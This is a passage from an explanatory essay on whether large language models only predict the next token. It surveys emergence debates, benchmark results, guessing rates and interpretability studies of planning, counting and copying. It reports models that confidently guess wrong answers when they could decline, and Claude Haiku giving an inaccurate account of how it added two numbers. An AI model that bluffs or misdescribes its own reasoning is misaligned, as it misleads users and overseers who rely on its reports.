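Results like these led some researchers to argue that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made this argument and called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

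In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such jumps can come from the way researchers keep score. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the answer has three digits, then:

chance of a correct answer = p × p × p

If errors in different digits are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Roughly doubling the model's size adds 21 percentage points, and then making it 13 times bigger adds another 50. Measured this way, the improvement is much less sudden. Other researchers doubt that a different measure would smooth out every jump.

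Even if every curve were smooth, that would not support the limits claim, which says that a predictor cannot reason, however large it gets. A model that improves slowly to 80% still gets 80% of the sums right. Smooth improvement would make new abilities easier to forecast. It might also support the size claim, because it would mean that making the same machine larger improves the skills it already has.

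Krakauer and colleagues have a different objection to the word "emergence". They point out that emergence in physics requires a simpler level of description, as when engineers treat water as a fluid and ignore its molecules. It doesn't require a sudden change. To show emergence in an LLM, researchers would need to find a simplified internal model of this kind, which test scores alone can't reveal.

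They also separate capability from intelligence, which they take to mean solving many problems with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator is very capable but not intelligent in this sense, and they consider it unproven that LLMs are. This is a better argument for caution than the keyboard comparison because it depends on how a machine solves problems, not on whether its output is a prediction. Its conclusion is also weaker than the limits claim, because it allows LLMs to surpass people at many tasks.

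### Where the training still shows

The best behavioural evidence for the comparison with predictive text comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so what the sentence says should make no difference. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

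The phone keyboard does much the same when it changes "food luck" to "good luck" for someone who meant "food luck". This is useful in a keyboard, which has to work from unreliable taps. But GPT-4 had a clear message to decode and still tended to produce familiar sentences.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). On the cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. The new training had not removed the effect, but o1 did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on probable ones, which is evidence against the weakness being a fixed limit. Both models are now old, so these percentages are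 a poor guide to current chatbots' scores.

### What the best models can do now

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it before.

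Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, when allowed to use tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the leading models scored below 10%.

One can still say that such systems don't really reason, if reasoning requires consciousness or a human way of thinking, but then the claim about their limits no longer predicts what they will fail to do. Auchincloss and Harper used that claim to warn about what to expect from the technology, and it has been a poor forecast.

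### Do predictors have to bluff?

The comparison has held up better as a warning about made-up answers. Bergstrom and West attribute these to a text predictor's lack of any sense of truth. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its AA-Omniscience test takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how many it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

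| Model | Guessed when it lacked the right answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). These figures are not overall error rates. A model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at, and a model can get a low rate by declining to answer too often.

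All four models produce their answers one token at a time, but this doesn't force them to guess. Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer 96% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The differences between the models probably come largely from post-training, which can reward a model for guessing or for declining to answer, although the companies don't publish enough detail to confirm this.

Teachers are still right to tell students that a fluent answer may be false, especially when a leading model guesses 59% of the time. But the usual explanation needs to change, because how often a chatbot guesses depends partly on how its company trained it, and another company's chatbot may guess far less.

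## What researchers find inside the networks

Researchers have to look at the numbers inside a model to learn how it reached its answer, because a test score doesn't show this. For example, two models could complete the same rhyming couplet, one by choosing the rhyme before starting the line and the other by choosing it only when the rhyme was needed.

A single number inside a transformer rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the network uses it for many unrelated purposes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a second network to imitate much of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The second network has 30 million parts called features, nearly all of which are inactive for any given text. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that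 activate it most. One feature might respond to Texas, and another might become active just before the name of a capital city.

Researchers then trace which features raise or lower which others. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, along with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But the trace describes the imitation of Haiku, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers turned down the Texas features in Haiku and turned up California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

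Without that last step, they would have had only a correlation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information out of a network's internal numbers, to predict what this model will write many steps later, even though the model isn't planning anything. But if changing a feature changes the output in the predicted way, the model must be using that feature.

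### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. A model that improvises looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. A model that plans settles on "rabbit" in advance and writes the rest of the line to get there. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, and tested for it in four steps:

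1. They traced which features led to "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".
2. They turned down the "rabbit" features at the line break. Haiku then ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
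3. They turned down both candidates and turned up a "green" feature from another poem. This made "green" a likely ending, although it doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other token had no effect.
4. They traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce it, by way of features for comparisons.

The fourth step is the strongest evidence that Haiku did more than store a rhyme for later. Otherwise, the middle of the line would have stayed the same, but "a powerful habit" drops the word "like."

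The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After the line "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," injecting "green" led Haiku to write "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the features they identified don't capture all of its plans. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from those successes. The study is therefore strong evidence that Haiku can plan a line of verse, but it gives little indication of how often it does.

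### Do other models plan?

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic keeps Haiku's parameters private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, ran a simpler one on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded a model's internal state near the end of first lines with different rhymes, and calculated the difference:

change = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" lines − average state for "-ing" lines)

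They then added this change at a single token. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 had followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan.

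That conclusion may be too generous. The change worked in every model when made at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed a pronounced effect when it was made at the line break. Changing the state at "wing" is close to changing the word that the next line has to rhyme with, and an improvising model would respond to that too. A second test gives better evidence. The researchers hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and had the model complete the line again. The model found the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line were already making that rhyme more likely.

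Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how models write rhyming couplets, comparing the information a probe could read at the line break with the information the model used. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a different couplet. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of lines switched to the other couplet's rhyme, but almost none did in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Those two models kept drawing on the last word of the first line and made little use of the rhyme information at the line break.

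Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that they seldom plan far ahead in couplets. The researchers could push the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the middle of the line didn't lead up to it any better than before. The models did plan one word ahead. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" needs "an" next, because the word after that is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and the largest usually got it right. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. When a larger model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely.

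To predict "an" rather than "a", a model has to work out the word that comes after it. Training a model only to predict the next token can therefore reward it for computing later ones, so a model that predicts the next token could also plan ahead.

### Counting characters

Emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. The line break is a token, so this is purely next-token prediction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Haiku does it.

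In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached character 42 with the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right prediction is a line break. A person can see the margin, but Haiku receives only a list of token numbers. It has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

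Haiku represents the count as a position along a curve. The researchers averaged its internal state at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions held 95% of the variation. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, a little like a coiled spring. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would need only one, but 41 and 42 would be too close together to tell apart unless the values in the internal state became enormous.

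Haiku has a similar curve for the line width. Some of the transformer's parallel attention calculations, called attention heads, rotate one curve against the other so that they match when the count is slightly below the width, which means the end of the line is near. Several heads do this for different distances, and together they give the number of characters left.

A probe that assumed a straight scale could read the count almost perfectly even though Haiku doesn't store it that way, so the researchers needed interventions here too. Removing the six dimensions seriously damaged predictions only when the next token was a line break. Overwriting the count in the "aluminum" example changed whether Haiku broke the line.

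*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained only on line breaks. Its counting curve formed just as its predictions became accurate, and removing the curve's dimensions earlier in training had no effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks, which is slight evidence against the claim that large language models are just bigger predictive text.

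A table of word counts could record how often a line break follows "also called". But it couldn't predict the break correctly for both "tin" and "aluminum", because whether the line breaks depends on the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word.

### Copying from the prompt

Some of what researchers find is much closer to phone predictive text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head has already marked each token with the one before it, so "sat" carries a mark for "cat". At the second "cat", the other head, which Olsson and colleagues call an induction head, attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

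This resembles a two-word count table made from the prompt alone, but the rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training. The researchers also suspect that these heads can match words with similar meanings, which would let them do more than copy.

Induction heads form early in training, just as models become much better at in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling these heads in small models removed much of that ability, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial sequences to chance, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context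 Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mostly to function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples illustrate, so copying by induction heads is probably only part of the explanation.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, which had generated the orbits:

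force ∝ (mass 1 × mass 2) / distance²

They trained the model a little further to predict the forces, then had a program search for the formula that best fit its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × mass 1)), which ignores distance. When the researchers repeated the search with a simple method that had the true masses and positions, they got Newton's law every time, so the search was not at fault.

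They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models almost always chose legal moves, but when one had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. It had learned enough of the board to predict the next move.

The orbit model was not an LLM and had not been trained on physics textbooks. In an extra test, the researchers gave three LLMs from 2025 the forces at 10 of 450 points in an orbit, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the LLMs' estimates for the other points were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, but the LLMs' training text must have contained Newton's law many times.

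Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute that result to the experiment's set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model started with no information about which positions were close together. A transformer given ordinary numbers instead, with some noise added in training, came to represent the size and shape of each orbit's ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits before Newton. When it could see only the last two positions, it represented the forces in Newton's theory instead.

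A predictor can learn Newton's law if its designers push it that way. But the version with ellipses predicted better, so good prediction alone did not favor Newton's law. The evidence for the forces also comes from probes, which show that the forces can be read from inside the model, but not that the model uses them.

### A very flexible average

The economist Brad DeLong objects to the whole vocabulary of planning and reasoning. In April 2025 DeLong, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, answered an enthusiastic account of the rhyme study by calling LLMs "kernel-smoother functions". A kernel smoother estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with closer cases counting for more:

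estimate = sum of (closeness × known value) / sum of closeness

DeLong reasons that a string of twenty words has almost never been written before, unless it is a quotation or a cliché, so a model must fill the gaps between texts it has seen. An estate agent does the same when pricing a house from recent sales of similar houses nearby. Comparing a model to a brain makes its behaviour harder to explain.

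Part of this is right. Attention is an average weighted by similarity, and a machine that fills gaps between examples should do badly far from them, as the orbit model did. But a plain smoother has no "Texas" step that someone could replace with "California", and calling Haiku's whole calculation interpolation would obscure the steps that the researchers found. DeLong accepts that the rhyme study shows interesting things about how the model works, but he wants to know why it works that way, which the study doesn't address.

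### Arguments from evolution and atoms

Scott Alexander builds a general argument on findings like these in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Its premises are roughly these:

1. The process that shapes a system is one thing, and what happens inside the finished system is another.
2. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either.
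3. Next-token prediction is a process that shapes LLMs.

We therefore can't infer what happens inside a model from its training task, and Alexander uses the line-break study to show how strange its inner workings can be. He adds that the brain also learns largely by predicting, in its case the next sensation, so if learning by prediction ruled out thought, people couldn't think either.

The first three premises are enough to show that "cannot reason" doesn't follow from "trained to predict". The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because an LLM outputs a prediction each time it runs, while a person doing a sum isn't reproducing. This difference matters little if one prediction can involve a lot of calculation, as it does with line breaks.

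The premise about the brain is weaker. It rests on predictive coding, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's learning that theory explains. Alexander calls the parallel "very close (not exact)". People can also change what they sense next by moving, while a model in pretraining receives fixed text.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that it ends in 5. When they asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. For arithmetic, this casts doubt on Alexander's further claim that, above the level of strange curves, the processes in both people and AIs look like normal thinking.

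In *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, Stephen Turner (2026) argues that describing a person as "just" atoms is accurate but useless, because memories and decisions are real patterns that emerge at a higher level. Turner says that describing an LLM as "just next-token prediction" makes the same mistake, but grants that AI has real limitations.

This is a good reply to the word "just", but it doesn't show that any particular pattern exists, since a rock is also made of atoms and a phone keyboard also predicts the next word. Someone has to find the higher-level pattern, and Krakauer and colleagues asked for one, a simpler internal description that accounts for the behaviour. The character count is a fair candidate, though only for one narrow task.

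### Computing and understanding

These findings are good evidence that LLMs compute more than word frequencies. Whether they understand anything depends on what "understand" means. As with reasoning, these experiments can't test for understanding if the definition requires consciousness.

A more modest definition would require a model to represent the thing it is writing about and use that representation to get its answer. Haiku did this when it inferred Texas from the city and then the capital from Texas. This is a small piece of reasoning, of the kind Bergstrom and West warn students not to assume models do.

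A stricter definition would also require the knowledge to carry over to new problems. The orbit model's knowledge did not, but some of Haiku's arithmetic does. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped that feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998.
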